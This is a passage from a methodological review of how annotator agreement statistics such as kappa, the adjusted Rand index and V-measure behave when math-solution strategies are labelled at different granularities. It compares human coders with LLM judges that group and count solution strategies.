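Warrens (2008) proved in *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* that this formula is equivalent to the adjusted Rand index. For the careful field-level and decisive-move annotators of the eight solutions, a = 3, b = 8, c = 1 and d = 16, so their kappa is 0.24.

An annotator who makes a real mistake can score higher than the field-level annotator, who made none. Suppose an annotator labels by decisive move but swaps S4 and S5, which groups a discriminant solution with a derivative one and a tangent-line solution with another derivative one. Against the correct decisive-move groups, this annotator's kappa is 0.42.

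Kappa is even lower when an execution-level annotator puts every solution in its own group. This annotator never answers "same", so ad and bc are both zero, and kappa is exactly 0 against any other partition that joins at least one pair, however carefully the annotator read the solutions.

Kappa over pairs can differ from kappa over labels, even though the formula is the same. The 100-solution table has a kappa of 0.70 over labels but 0.64 over its 4,950 pairs. Merging labels never lowers raw agreement over labels, but it can lower raw agreement over pairs. When square and discriminant are merged into "algebraic", raw agreement over pairs falls from 0.84 to 0.68, and kappa over pairs falls from 0.64 to 0.34. Agreement can fall if, for instance, both annotators call one solution square, but A calls another discriminant and B calls it tangent line. Before the merger, both annotators treat the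 two solutions as different. Afterwards, A treats them as the same because both are algebraic, while B still treats them as different.

### Fine labels make "same" pairs rare

Among the eight solutions, the number of "same" pairs drops from 11 at the field level to none at the execution level. The next table shows how this affects agreement for 16 solutions (120 pairs) split into equal-sized groups. Its third column gives the raw agreement expected by chance if both annotators label the correct number of pairs "same".

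| True groups | "Same" pairs | Agreement by chance | Kappa if each annotator gets 5% of pairs wrong | Kappa if one annotator swaps two solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 8 | 56 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 4 groups of 4 | 24 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 8 groups of 2 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

The column on 5% errors applies to annotators who judge each pair separately and make their mistakes independently. Their raw agreement is 0.905 in every row, but kappa falls from 0.81 to 0.51 as the groups get smaller. This happens because "same" pairs become so rare that, even at a constant error rate, mistakes make up a large share of the "same" answers. A study could avoid this by choosing pairs so that about half are the same, but its kappa would then not apply to pairs drawn at random.

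The trend reverses when annotators sort whole sets into groups. Swapping two solutions between groups of eight changes whether 28 pairs count as different, while swapping them between groups of two changes only four, so the same mistake lowers kappa less at the fine level. Whether finer labels appear less reliable depends partly on whether annotators compared pairs or formed groups.

Raw agreement over pairs, also called the Rand index, counts pairs that both annotators keep apart as agreement. Most pairs are usually of this kind, but they are only weak evidence that the annotators see the same groups. According to *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019), this is why the index generally falls between about 0.70 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, two partitions of 1,056 objects agree perfectly on 16 small groups and are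 completely mixed up on four large ones. The Rand index is 0.78, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.14.

Group size still affects the index after adjusting for chance, because the number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size. When Warrens and van der Hoef reversed the example, so that agreement was perfect on the large groups and the small ones were mixed up, the adjusted index was 0.97.

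This matters for strategy counts, where the rare strategies are often the ones of interest. Suppose 12 of 16 correct rollouts use one common strategy and the other four each use a different rare one. One annotator finds all five strategies, while another groups the four rare rollouts as one strategy and finds two. Their raw agreement over pairs is 0.95 and their kappa is 0.90, although one count is two and a half times the other. A high kappa therefore does not guarantee similar counts, and a study that uses counts should compare the annotators' counts directly.

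### Partial credit for near misses

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit and still corrects for chance. Each pair of labels receives a disagreement weight v, from 0 for identical labels to 1 for a complete disagreement:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of v × observed share) / (sum of v × expected share)

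In the 100-solution table, half credit for confusing discriminant with tangent line raises kappa from 0.70 to 0.82. Full credit raises it to 1.00, the same as merging the two labels. Half credit for confusing square with discriminant lowers kappa from 0.70 to 0.63, because the annotators never confused those two labels, so the credit only raises expected agreement.

Landis and Koch applied a series of such weights to diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. Two neurologists had classified 149 patients in Winnipeg as certain, probable, possible or doubtful cases. The published counts give a kappa of 0.21 when only exact matches count as agreement. Treating certain and probable as equivalent raises it to 0.33, and also treating possible and doubtful as equivalent raises it to 0.41. If diagnoses in any two neighbouring classes count as agreement, kappa is 0.60.

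Merging labels could not reproduce that last step, because merging "certain" with "probable", "probable" with "possible", and "possible" with "doubtful" would leave a single class. Weights avoid this problem. They suit strategies because closeness between solutions can form a chain, as it does from S2 to S3 to S4.

When labels form a tree, the weights can be based on its structure. Geertzen and Bunt (2006), in *Measuring annotator agreement in a complex hierarchical dialogue act annotation scheme*, did this for labels that describe what an utterance does in a conversation. The label "check" is one level below "yes-no question" because a check is a yes-no question whose speaker already suspects the answer. If one annotator chose "yes-no question" and another chose "check", their agreement counted as 0.75. Labels two levels apart on the same branch counted as 0.75², or about 0.56, and labels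 on different branches counted as 0.

Kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on labels for the task the speakers were discussing, and from 0.21 to 0.57 on labels for feedback about the speaker's own understanding. The annotations had not changed, so the increases measure how much of the disagreement was about specificity. They also depend on the choice of 0.75, which Geertzen and Bunt call plausible but did not derive from data. The feedback calculation left out cases where only one annotator gave a feedback label, so it covers only about a third of the cases where at least one did.

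A similar score would help when one annotator writes "algebraic" and another writes "square", since a square argument is a kind of algebraic argument. It would not help with S3 and S4. Each label in a tree can have only one parent, but "discriminant" belongs under algebra when labels are grouped by field and under "a real root must exist" when they are grouped by decisive move. Researchers would have to choose one tree or set the weights by hand. Either way, they should fix the weights before seeing the annotations. Otherwise, they could raise kappa by giving credit for whichever labels the annotators happened to confuse.

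### Separate scores for splitting and merging

The two Wallace indices can show whether an annotator's groups are too fine or too coarse, which a single agreement score cannot. They are a/(a + b) and a/(a + c), and each is the share of one annotator's "same" pairs that the other also joins. Warrens and van der Hoef show that many common indices are built from them. The decisive-move annotator joins 3 of the field-level annotator's 11 pairs, or 27%, while the field-level annotator joins 3 of the other's 4, or 75%. This imbalance suggests that the two annotators group at different levels. For the annotator who exchanged S4 and S5, both shares are 50%, which suggests mistakes at the same level.

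Homogeneity and completeness make a similar distinction when one partition serves as the reference, as Rosenberg and Hirschberg explain in *V-Measure* (2007). A grouping is homogeneous if no group mixes reference strategies, and complete if no reference strategy is spread over several groups. Let C be the reference strategies and K the groups under test:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

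H(C) is the entropy of the reference strategies, which measures the uncertainty about the strategy of a randomly chosen solution. H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains after learning which group the solution is in. Low homogeneity therefore indicates that different strategies were wrongly merged, and low completeness indicates that a single strategy was split across groups. The table compares three groupings of the eight solutions with the decisive-move groups.

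| Grouping | Raw agreement over pairs | Kappa over pairs | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field groups | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Decisive-move groups with S4 and S5 exchanged | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Execution groups | 0.86 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The exchange and execution groups have the same raw agreement but differ in the last two columns. The execution groups never mix two moves, so all of their error is over-splitting. The field groups err mostly by mixing moves, but they also separate S3 from S4, which brings their completeness below 1.

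However, these scores are not corrected for chance, so they overrate fine groupings of small sets. Rosenberg and Hirschberg say that putting every item in its own group should score very poorly on completeness, but here it still scores 0.67 because the reference groups contain only two solutions each. The execution groups even have the highest V-measure, the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, at 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the exchange and 0.64 for the field groups. Reporting the two scores separately, with kappa over pairs beside them, is safer.

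### When higher agreement is not worth having

Some merger nearly always raises kappa, so a researcher could keep merging labels until the figure looks acceptable. In Warrens's example, which uses the occupations of about 3,500 British fathers and sons, merging one category after another raises kappa from 0.182 to 0.406, while merging different categories lowers it to −0.282. Warrens cautions against choosing categories by statistical criteria alone, because the merged scale may be more reliable but lack face validity, meaning it no longer appears to measure what it was meant to.

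Whether it is valid to merge discriminant with tangent line depends on the question. Merging is right for counting decisive moves, and the perfect kappa it produces is welcome. But in a study of whether training makes a model abandon geometry, merging would erase the distinction being studied. That study would need the field labels despite their kappa of 0.52, and a better way to raise agreement would be to give clearer instructions on when a solution counts as geometric. Merging all labels into one would make raw and expected agreement both 1, so kappa would be undefined (0/0), and every problem would have a strategy count of one.

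## How well people agree

Three studies report how often people agree about the strategies in correct math solutions. Lee and colleagues asked people to judge pairs of solutions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, coders sorted human solutions into families. In *Can LLMs simulate the same correct solutions to free-response math problems*, Asano, Litman and Walker (2025) labelled the formulas behind students' spoken solutions.

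| Study | What two people had to agree on | Closest level | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Which strategies a problem's solutions contain | Decisive move | 180 slots | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether two solutions follow the same approach | Mixed | 80 pairs | 0.80 | about 0.6 (estimate) |
| Asano and colleagues | Which formula a solution uses | Execution | 404 solutions | – | 0.49 |

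In the table, the kappa for agreement between people is highest for decisive moves and lowest for execution. But the three kappas measure different things on different material, and those differences could account for most of the gap between them.

### Same or different approach

Lee and colleagues made four pairs of solutions for each of 20 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They discarded solutions with faulty reasoning, labelled the rest themselves, and kept a problem only if one model's solutions included two pairs that used the same approach and two that used different approaches. The annotators, unpaid graduate student volunteers, did not see these labels. They agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, and Lee and colleagues settled the other 16.

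The study reports no kappa, but its balanced design allows an estimate. If annotators answered "same" about half the time, as the design implies, they would agree by chance on half the pairs, and kappa would be (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. The estimate is not very sensitive to this assumption, since kappa would still be 0.58 if both annotators answered "same" 60% of the time.

If each annotator still mislabeled about 11% of pairs, kappa would be lower for pairs drawn at random from a model's rollouts, where "same" pairs are rarer. It would be 0.49 for 16 solutions in four equal groups and 0.27 for 16 in eight groups of two.

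The wording of the task may explain some of the disagreements. Annotators judged whether two solutions use the same "high-level mathematical approach", and the form lists tools, structural definitions and viewpoint as things to consider. It omits the rule, included in the paper's definition, that a difference in one respect is enough to make two solutions different. Two annotators could therefore both follow the form and still disagree about S3 and S4, one calling them the same because both require a real root and the other calling them different because only S4 involves drawing a curve. Each person gave only about nine answers, too few to show whether the disagreements came from a few people with unusual standards or from a few difficult pairs.

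### Agreement by branch of mathematics

Annotators agreed on 91% of the pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Every problem had two pairs of each kind, so kappa can be calculated the same way within each branch. Kappa is about 0.8 for intermediate algebra and about 0.3 for each of the other two.

These figures come from only 20 problems. With four pairs per problem and 64 agreements in total, the published percentages fit only one split: 40 of 44 pairs in algebra, 8 of 12 in a second branch, and 16 of 24 in the third. The branch with 12 pairs therefore had only three problems, and its 67% reflects four disagreements. If all 80 pairs were independent, a gap this large between algebra and the rest would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But pairs from the same problem are not independent, and two or three confusing problems could account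 for much of the gap.

There is a plausible reason for geometry to be harder, which an example from *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates. In a regular hexagon ABCDEF with sides of length 1, X, Y and Z are the midpoints of AB, CD and EF. The problem asks for the area where triangles ACE and XYZ overlap. The human solutions form three families:

- cutting the region, or what lies outside it, into standard shapes and computing their areas;
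- using symmetry to divide the figure into matching pieces and counting them;
- transforming the figure into a simpler one with the same ratio of areas.

GPT-5.4 solved the problem in two ways. One solution subtracts three corner triangles from XYZ, which gives 9√3/16 − 3(√3/32) = 15√3/32. The other starts with a central triangle inside ACE and adds three side triangles, which gives 3√3/16 + 3(3√3/32) = 15√3/32. In the final coding, the subtraction is in the first family and the addition is in the third, as a transformation. But both solutions cut up a region, compute areas, and use rotational symmetry to show that the three smaller triangles are congruent. Another coder could reasonably put both in the first family or argue for the second.

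Geometric solutions often combine a dissection, a symmetry and a calculation of lengths, so a coder has to decide which is decisive. Counting problems raise the same difficulty, as in the inclusion-exclusion solution to the tower problem. In algebra, the decisive step may be easier to spot because it often has a name, such as "discriminant". Lee and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they recommend studying it further, along with the effect of annotators' mathematical backgrounds.

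### Whether coders list the same strategies

The much higher kappa in *Beyond Accuracy* comes from an easier test. Two pairs of coders grouped human solutions to 30 of the 80 problems:

| Coders | Problems | Slots | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 | 84 | 89.3% | 0.786 |
| C and D | 16 | 96 | 96.9% | 0.934 |
| Pooled | 30 | 180 | 93.3% | 0.865 |

Coders invented their own names for strategies, so the researchers first decided which names meant the same thing and gave each shared meaning a slot. They then recorded whether each coder had used that slot. Kappa is therefore calculated over slots, not over solutions or pairs of solutions. It measures how often two coders list the same strategies for a problem once the researchers have matched their names. It does not measure whether the coders assign the same solutions to each strategy.

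Agreement over slots can be much higher than agreement over pairs of solutions. In the eight-solution example, one coder sorts by decisive move but swaps S4 and S5. This coder still lists the same four strategies as a coder who makes no mistakes, so their agreement over slots is perfect, but their kappa over pairs is only 0.42. Agreement over slots still reflects some differences in granularity, because a coder who separates S3 from S4 fills a slot that a coder who merges them leaves empty.

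Many of the slots were probably empty for both coders. Both pairs had exactly six slots per problem, while the full set averages 2.7 strategies per problem. The pooled figures imply an agreement of 0.51 by chance, which is consistent with each coder using about 80 of the 180 slots. In that case, about 94 of the 168 agreements are on slots that both coders left empty. Excluding those, the coders agreed on about 74 of 86 slots, or 86%. Some problems in the full set also have only one recorded human solution, which leaves little to disagree about.

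After this check, the coders discussed their disagreements and applied the revised scheme to the remaining problems. The published agreement therefore comes from their first attempt, and the final families may be more consistent. Even so, 0.865 is a high estimate of how well two people working separately would agree when sorting solutions by decisive move.

### Formulas in students' speech

Asano and colleagues had the lowest kappa. Their labels were the finest, but the solutions they labelled were also the least clear. They used recordings of undergraduates, alone or in pairs, teaching ratio problems to a talking robot called Emma. One author devised the labels and trained other annotators to use them. Each label identified the formula behind a student's first solution to a problem, or to each step of a two-step problem.

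In one problem, Emma wants to waterproof herself. Her legs have a surface of 6 square inches and need 2 fluid ounces of paint, and each fluid ounce covers 3 square inches of her arms. If her body needs 3 fluid ounces, how large is its surface? The answer is 9 square inches, and there were five possible labels for this step:

| Label | Method | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| 1:3 | Take the ratio from the previous step and multiply by 3 | 78% |
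| 6:2 | Divide 6 by 2 to find the ratio, then multiply | 16% |
| Equation | Set surface divided by paint equal to 3 and solve | 5% |
| Unit rate | Divide the paint by ⅓ fluid ounce per square inch | 0% |
| Increment | Add the 3 square inches that one more ounce covers to the first 6 | 0% |

These are execution-level labels. The first four methods rely on a constant ratio, and only the last uses a different approach. Merging those four would give every student's solution to this step the same label, which would remove all the recorded disagreement and all the variety.

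Asano and colleagues attribute the average kappa of 0.491 to ambiguity in what students said. In one dialogue, two students discuss multiplying by three, tell Emma to use the ratio from the previous step, and then tell her to multiply the paint by that ratio. An annotator has to infer a single formula from these partial hints. The solutions that LLMs wrote for the same problems were clearer, so only one author labelled them. Without a second set of labels, we can't tell how much agreement would improve for written solutions with equally fine labels.

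Kappa also looks low because one label is so common. Given the label shares in the table, two annotators would agree by chance 64% of the time, so a kappa of 0.49 on this step would correspond to raw agreement of about 82%. That is slightly above the 80% that Lee and colleagues found, even though their kappa was higher.

### The missing comparison

Isolating the effect of label fineness would require the same people to label the strategies in the same math solutions at two or more levels of detail. No study appears to have done this. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar design. Its annotators labeled 38 solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, giving each of 915 paragraphs one of three labels and each of 3,087 sentences one of seven. But the labels name phases of work,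 such as planning or verifying, and two solutions with different strategies can go through the same phases.

Those two sets of labels are not nested either. A sentence that plans how to check an answer is labelled "Plan", although its paragraph is labelled "Verify". *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) does judge whether solutions differ in method, first with a coarse check and then a fine one, but its evaluators are language models.

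Research in mathematics education may also offer evidence on agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* bases its idea of a distinct strategy on Roza Leikin's research into mathematical creativity and flexibility. It considers the procedural flexibility that Jon Star and Bethany Rittle-Johnson studied in equation solving too fine to count as a change of strategy. The two lines of research therefore seem to use different levels of detail, but *Beyond Accuracy* cites no agreement figures from either.

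### Coarser labels for the same answers

The closest substitute for evidence on math solutions comes from word-sense labelling, in which an annotator reads a word in context and chooses its meaning from a list. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), three professional lexicographers independently labelled 363 words in context, using senses from WordNet, a large lexical database. The researchers then replaced each chosen sense with a broader concept and measured agreement again. The lexicographers did no new labelling, so only the fineness of the labels changed.

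| | WordNet senses | Broader concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All three lexicographers agree | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Kappa for three annotators (Fleiss's kappa) | 0.537 | 0.740 |
| Average chance of agreement between two random choices from an item's list | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Kappa corrected for that chance | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Three lexicographers labeled the sense of "evidence" in a sentence reporting a ruling that there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two chose the everyday sense, a basis for belief, while the third chose the legal sense because the context was a court ruling. Both senses belong to one broader concept, so the disagreement disappears when that concept is used as the label. This happened to 42.7% of the items on which the three disagreed.

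Part of the rise in agreement would have occurred with any merging of senses. Merging them into broader concepts cut the average list from 7.7 options to 4.2, which makes chance agreement more likely. The standard kappa hardly corrects for this because it pools the senses of all the words, and two random choices from that pool would rarely match. Its expected chance agreement is at most 0.017, so it closely follows raw agreement, which merging cannot lower. Correcting for the length of each item's list gives lower kappas, but they still rise by 0.17.

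Philippov and colleagues also merged each word's senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the same number and sizes of groups. The random mergers raised Fleiss's kappa by 0.093 on average, and none raised it as much as the real concepts did (0.203). Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from having fewer labels, and the rest came from merging the senses that lexicographers confuse. A study that merges strategy labels could run the same check.

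The size of the improvement may not carry over to mathematics. The researchers selected these 363 items because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 configurations disagreed with the existing label, so the set is unusually difficult. The interface also highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had considered plausible. This may have drawn the lexicographers towards the same choices, although they were warned that the correct sense might not be highlighted.

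A more basic difference is that WordNet senses are nested in the broader concepts, so replacing senses with those concepts can only remove disagreements. Decisive moves are not nested in fields. Two annotators might agree that S3 and S4 both rest on the existence of a real root, but disagree about which field S4 belongs to. One might choose geometry because of the tangent line, and the other algebra because the line touches the curve when a discriminant is zero. Even raw agreement can therefore fall when annotators move to coarser labels, if the finer labels are not nested in them.

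Word senses can also be checked against dictionaries. Philippov and colleagues compared six ways of grouping senses with the consensus of five professional dictionaries. The concepts used here, which come from the inventory of the researchers' own company, matched best, at 76.5%. Strategies have no comparable dictionaries, so a merger of strategy labels that raises agreement could still be mathematically arbitrary.

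### What the labels sort by

Agreement can also depend on what the labels sort by. In *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (Zou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), three annotators classified the same 487 errors by learners of English under four taxonomies. Average kappa ranged from 0.633 to 0.798 depending on the taxonomy. Agreement was highest for a taxonomy based on parts of speech and the type of edit needed, which an annotator can largely identify from the correction. Agreement might differ as much between two equally fine sets of strategy labels if one named a visible tool and the other required a judgment about what makes the argument work.

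The lowest kappa, 0.633, has another likely cause. That taxonomy had no specific category for 84% of the errors, so annotators put them under "Other". Annotators who used "Other" that often would agree by chance at least 71% of the time, and a kappa of 0.633 would then imply raw agreement of about 89%. The strategy library of Liang and colleagues could also produce a low kappa despite high raw agreement on problems that people usually solve by calculus, because nearly all the solutions would go into its catch-all algebra template.

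### Finer units and finer labels

Studies also use "fine-grained" for judgments about smaller pieces of text. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' medical questions, with three physicians for each answer. The physicians rated the same answers at different times, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, covering up to six sentences per answer. Both kinds of rating used the same scale, so the labels were no finer for sentences than for whole answers.

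The table gives Randolph's kappa, which sets the agreement expected by chance at one divided by the number of possible ratings. For sentence ratings, the table gives one kappa for agreement on individual sentences and another for agreement after combining the ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer.

| What physicians rated | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
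| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Whether it communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated smaller units, but less about relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim on its own, whereas relevance depends on how several sentences work together. In a survey, the physicians also said that sentences were harder to rate when context mattered. The higher agreement on correctness does not necessarily mean that they were better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for one rating being much more common than the others, so it will be high if nearly every sentence is plainly correct.

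Strategy is more like relevance than correctness in this respect. S6, S7 and S8 all begin with a substitution, and only the later steps show whether the solver uses a known bound or a derivative. Annotators who labelled each line might agree that all three solutions start with a substitution, but they would still have to decide whether it was the decisive step or only preparation. Smaller units would probably help them check whether each step is valid, but they would still have to read the whole solution to judge its strategy.

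## How well language-model judges agree with people

An LLM judge also reads whole solutions, and it can read far more of them than a team of annotators can. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group up to 64 correct solutions to each of 150 problems, for about $7 per model evaluated. They could not check that many groups by hand, so they tested the judge on the 80 pairs of solutions their annotators had labelled.

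### Grouping a long list

The judge groups a long list of solutions in two passes. It first groups solutions within chunks of at most eight, then compares one representative from each group and merges the groups whose representatives it puts together. If there are 64 solutions in eight chunks and the judge finds three groups in each, it has to compare 24 representatives at once in the second pass, three times the first-pass limit. The second pass cannot split groups, so solutions wrongly grouped in the first pass stay together.

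The choice of representative can also change the count. Suppose one chunk contains S2 and S3 from the minimum problem, and another contains S4. The judge groups S2 and S3 because both use algebra on a quadratic. If S3 represents that group, the judge may merge it with S4 because both require a real root. S2 then shares a group with S4, although the judge never compared them. If S2 is the representative instead, S4 probably stays separate and the count is one higher.

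Hu and colleagues sample only eight rollouts per problem, so the judge reads them all in one query and no second pass is needed. The judge answers in ordinary prose, and another model extracts the groups from that answer.

### How the prompt sets the granularity

Lee and colleagues wrote a prompt to prevent over-splitting. Besides rules on doubtful cases, equivalent reformulations and one-sentence explanations, it lists differences that the judge must ignore, including variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail, algebraic tidying and verification steps. Before answering, the judge must check whether each pair of groups differs in core mechanism or only in execution details.

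These rules determine how finely the judge divides the solutions. One problem in the study is to find the length of CD, the bisector of the angle at C in a triangle with sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. Six solutions by one model all reach 4√10, and all start with the angle bisector theorem, which gives AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a formula for the length of an angle bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines.

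A judge that grouped the solutions by named tool would find three strategies. But the length formula is Stewart's theorem applied to an angle bisector, so the rule about equivalent reformulations is a reason to merge those two groups, which would leave two strategies. And a single sentence, "locate D, then calculate CD from the known lengths", arguably explains all six solutions, which would make them one strategy. The count depends on how much weight the judge gives each rule.

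Other prompts set the level differently:

| Prompt | Instruction | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, for solutions | Merge when in doubt | Coarser groups |
| Lee and colleagues, for plans | Do not merge plans just because they share a domain | Finer than the field level |
| Hu and colleagues, for mathematics | Separate only completely distinct overall strategies | Coarser groups |
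| Petrov and colleagues, for summaries | Avoid broad labels such as "use algebra" | Finer than the field level |

Lee and colleagues use two standards for when strategies count as different. They first had GPT-5.2 write several plans for each problem, and kept a problem only if a judge found at least three distinct approaches among the plans that worked. The prompt for that step favours splitting similar approaches, while the prompt later used to count strategies in a model's solutions favours merging them. A problem could therefore enter the study with three approaches but have only two by the second standard. This may be one reason why even the untrained 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 2.302 strategies in 16 solutions, though a model need not use every available strategy.

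Petrov and colleagues found that summarising each solution's core method before grouping made their judge's groups much more consistent. But a judge can produce the same groups every time and still disagree with people, if its groups are finer or coarser than theirs. No study appears to have given one judge the same math solutions with prompts asking for finer or coarser groups and compared each result with human labels.

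### Agreement on pairs of solutions

Lee and colleagues developed the prompt on a separate set that they had labelled themselves, and kept the 80 annotated pairs for the final test. GPT-5.2 matched the reference labels on 68 pairs, or 85%. It missed only two of the 64 pairs on which both annotators agreed, so it must have matched the reference on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs.

They repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 5, which also scored 85% overall but matched only 89.1% of the clear pairs. The counts work out as follows:

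| Judge | Clear pairs matched (of 64) | Disputed pairs matched (of 16) | All pairs matched (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 |

A judge guessing on the disputed pairs would match six or fewer about 23% of the time, so GPT-5.2's result on them is consistent with guessing. The 85% agreement mostly reflects how many clear pairs the set contains. If half the pairs had been disputed and the judge's match rate on each kind had stayed the same, its agreement would have been 67%.

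The ten mismatches on disputed pairs may not be errors, because the reference there is the researchers' own ruling on a question that had divided two annotators. Comparing GPT-5.2 with individual annotators avoids relying on that ruling. Each question had only two possible answers, so GPT-5.2 agreed with exactly one annotator on each disputed pair. Averaged over the two annotators, it therefore agreed on 70 of the 80 pairs (62 undisputed pairs plus half of the 16 disputed ones), or 87.5%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%. If "same" and "different" answers were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of 0.75 and 0.60.

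Any judge that matched the annotators on all 64 clear pairs would agree with the average annotator on 90% of the set, even if it guessed at random on the rest. The judge's agreement rate therefore doesn't show that it draws the boundary between same and different better than people do. Neither comparison shows where that boundary should be, and changing the granularity of the labels has the most effect on pairs near it.

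The two judges also disagreed with each other on some pairs, although their totals were identical. GPT-5.2 matched people on five more of the clear pairs than Claude did, while Claude matched them on five more of the disputed pairs. The judges must therefore have answered differently on at least 10 pairs, and the published figures allow up to 24. Their agreement with each other was between 70% and 87.5%.

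### Agreement on counts

A test on pairs doesn't show whether judges would count the same number of strategies. Lee and colleagues compared the two judges' counts for an untrained 3-billion-parameter model and four trained versions of it. One version had standard training, and the other three also got a reward for varied embeddings, wording or equations. The table gives the average number of strategies in 16 correct solutions.

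| Model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.302 | 2.129 |
| Standard training | 1.786 | 1.791 |
| Reward for varied embeddings | 1.853 | 1.766 |
| Reward for varied wording | 1.519 | 1.756 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.884 | 1.712 |

Every trained model has a lower count than the untrained one under both judges, but the order of the trained models depends on the judge. The reward for varied equations gives the highest count of the four under GPT-5.2 and the lowest under Claude. The gap between the highest and lowest trained models is also larger under GPT-5.2 (0.365) than under Claude (0.079).

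Such small differences would be doubtful even with a perfect judge. When the researchers retrained each model with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the count was between 0.09 and 0.14, depending on the method. They report no human counts for whole sets of solutions, so it is unknown how far off either judge's counts are.

### Judging whether plans are distinct

For the step that selected problems, Lee and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with human labels on 50 problems. Over five runs, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 0.964 and a recall of 0.871. Precision is the share of the judge's "distinct" decisions that the human labels confirm, and recall is the share of the cases labelled distinct that the judge finds. A further comparison varied both the model that wrote the plans and the model that judged them:

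| Plans by | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 0.980 | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.938 | 0.804 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.865 | 0.804 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.2 | 0.930 | 0.714 |

Recall is lower than precision in every row, so the judges missed distinct cases more often than they accepted false ones. The early prompts caused the opposite error, over-splitting. The judges may miss cases because a rule in the plan prompt sets the number of approaches to one whenever a single standard method solves the problem. Missing cases does little harm in this step because it only shrinks the set of problems, whereas a false acceptance would admit a problem with too few strategies. The same tendency would make a count of strategies too low.

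### Matching solutions to a list

*Beyond Accuracy* gives its two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, a list of human strategy families for each problem, so they do not have to choose how fine the labels should be. Each judge also receives the problem, one solution to label, four hand-coded examples and any notes about which methods count as equivalent. It must choose one family from the list, "novel" if none fits, or "uncertain" if the solution is too vague or overlaps several families.

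The two AI coders agreed on the strategy for 85.4% of 924 solutions, with a kappa of 0.805. People then reviewed 261 solutions on which the coders had agreed. They chose the same strategy as the coders for 84.7% of these, with a kappa of 0.793, and a different strategy for the other 40 or so.

The second kappa is probably too high, because the sample leaves out the solutions on which the two AI coders disagreed. A person can agree with at most one of the coders on those solutions, so agreement with the average coder cannot exceed 50% there. Across both kinds of solution, a person would agree with the average AI coder at most about 80% of the time. Agreement could be as low as 72% if people chose a third label whenever the coders disagreed.

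A list makes labels more stable for two reasons. People have already decided which differences matter, so the judge only has to recognise them. The judge also labels each solution separately, so the label can't change with the other solutions in the batch. Under free grouping, S3 and S4 might be grouped together when the other solutions all use calculus, but separated when they are the only two in the batch.

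However, a stable level need not be a sensible one. One problem in *Beyond Accuracy* comes down to finding the smallest positive m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17², or 289. Two of the three families on its list start from the numbers a = 2, 8, 9 and 15, for which a⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17, and adjust each by a multiple of 17. The first family substitutes a + 17k and expands. The second uses Hensel's lemma, a general rule for making this kind of adjustment. Both lead to the same condition on k:

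(a⁴ + 1)/17 + 4a³k ≡ 0 (mod 17)

For a = 8 this gives k = 6 and the answer, m = 110. The two families differ only in execution, since the solver either expands the power directly or cites the lemma. The third family writes the solutions as powers of a single number, so its decisive move is different from that of the other two. The AI coders agreed on all three model solutions published for this problem and assigned two of them to the Hensel family. A named lemma is easy to recognise, so a list can produce high agreement on a distinction that hardly matters.

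For this problem, the coders also received a note to consider only how a solution finds m, not how it finds the prime 17. Such notes also affect how fine the labels are, because they determine which part of a solution can contain the decisive move.

### Families that overlap

Agreement is harder to reach when the families on a list overlap. Another problem asks for the size of the largest set of numbers from 1 to 25 in which no two elements, the same or different, add up to an element of the set. The answer is 13. The first family on the list compares the set with a shifted or reflected copy of itself. The second adds the smallest element to every element and shows that a larger set would produce more distinct numbers than the range allows.

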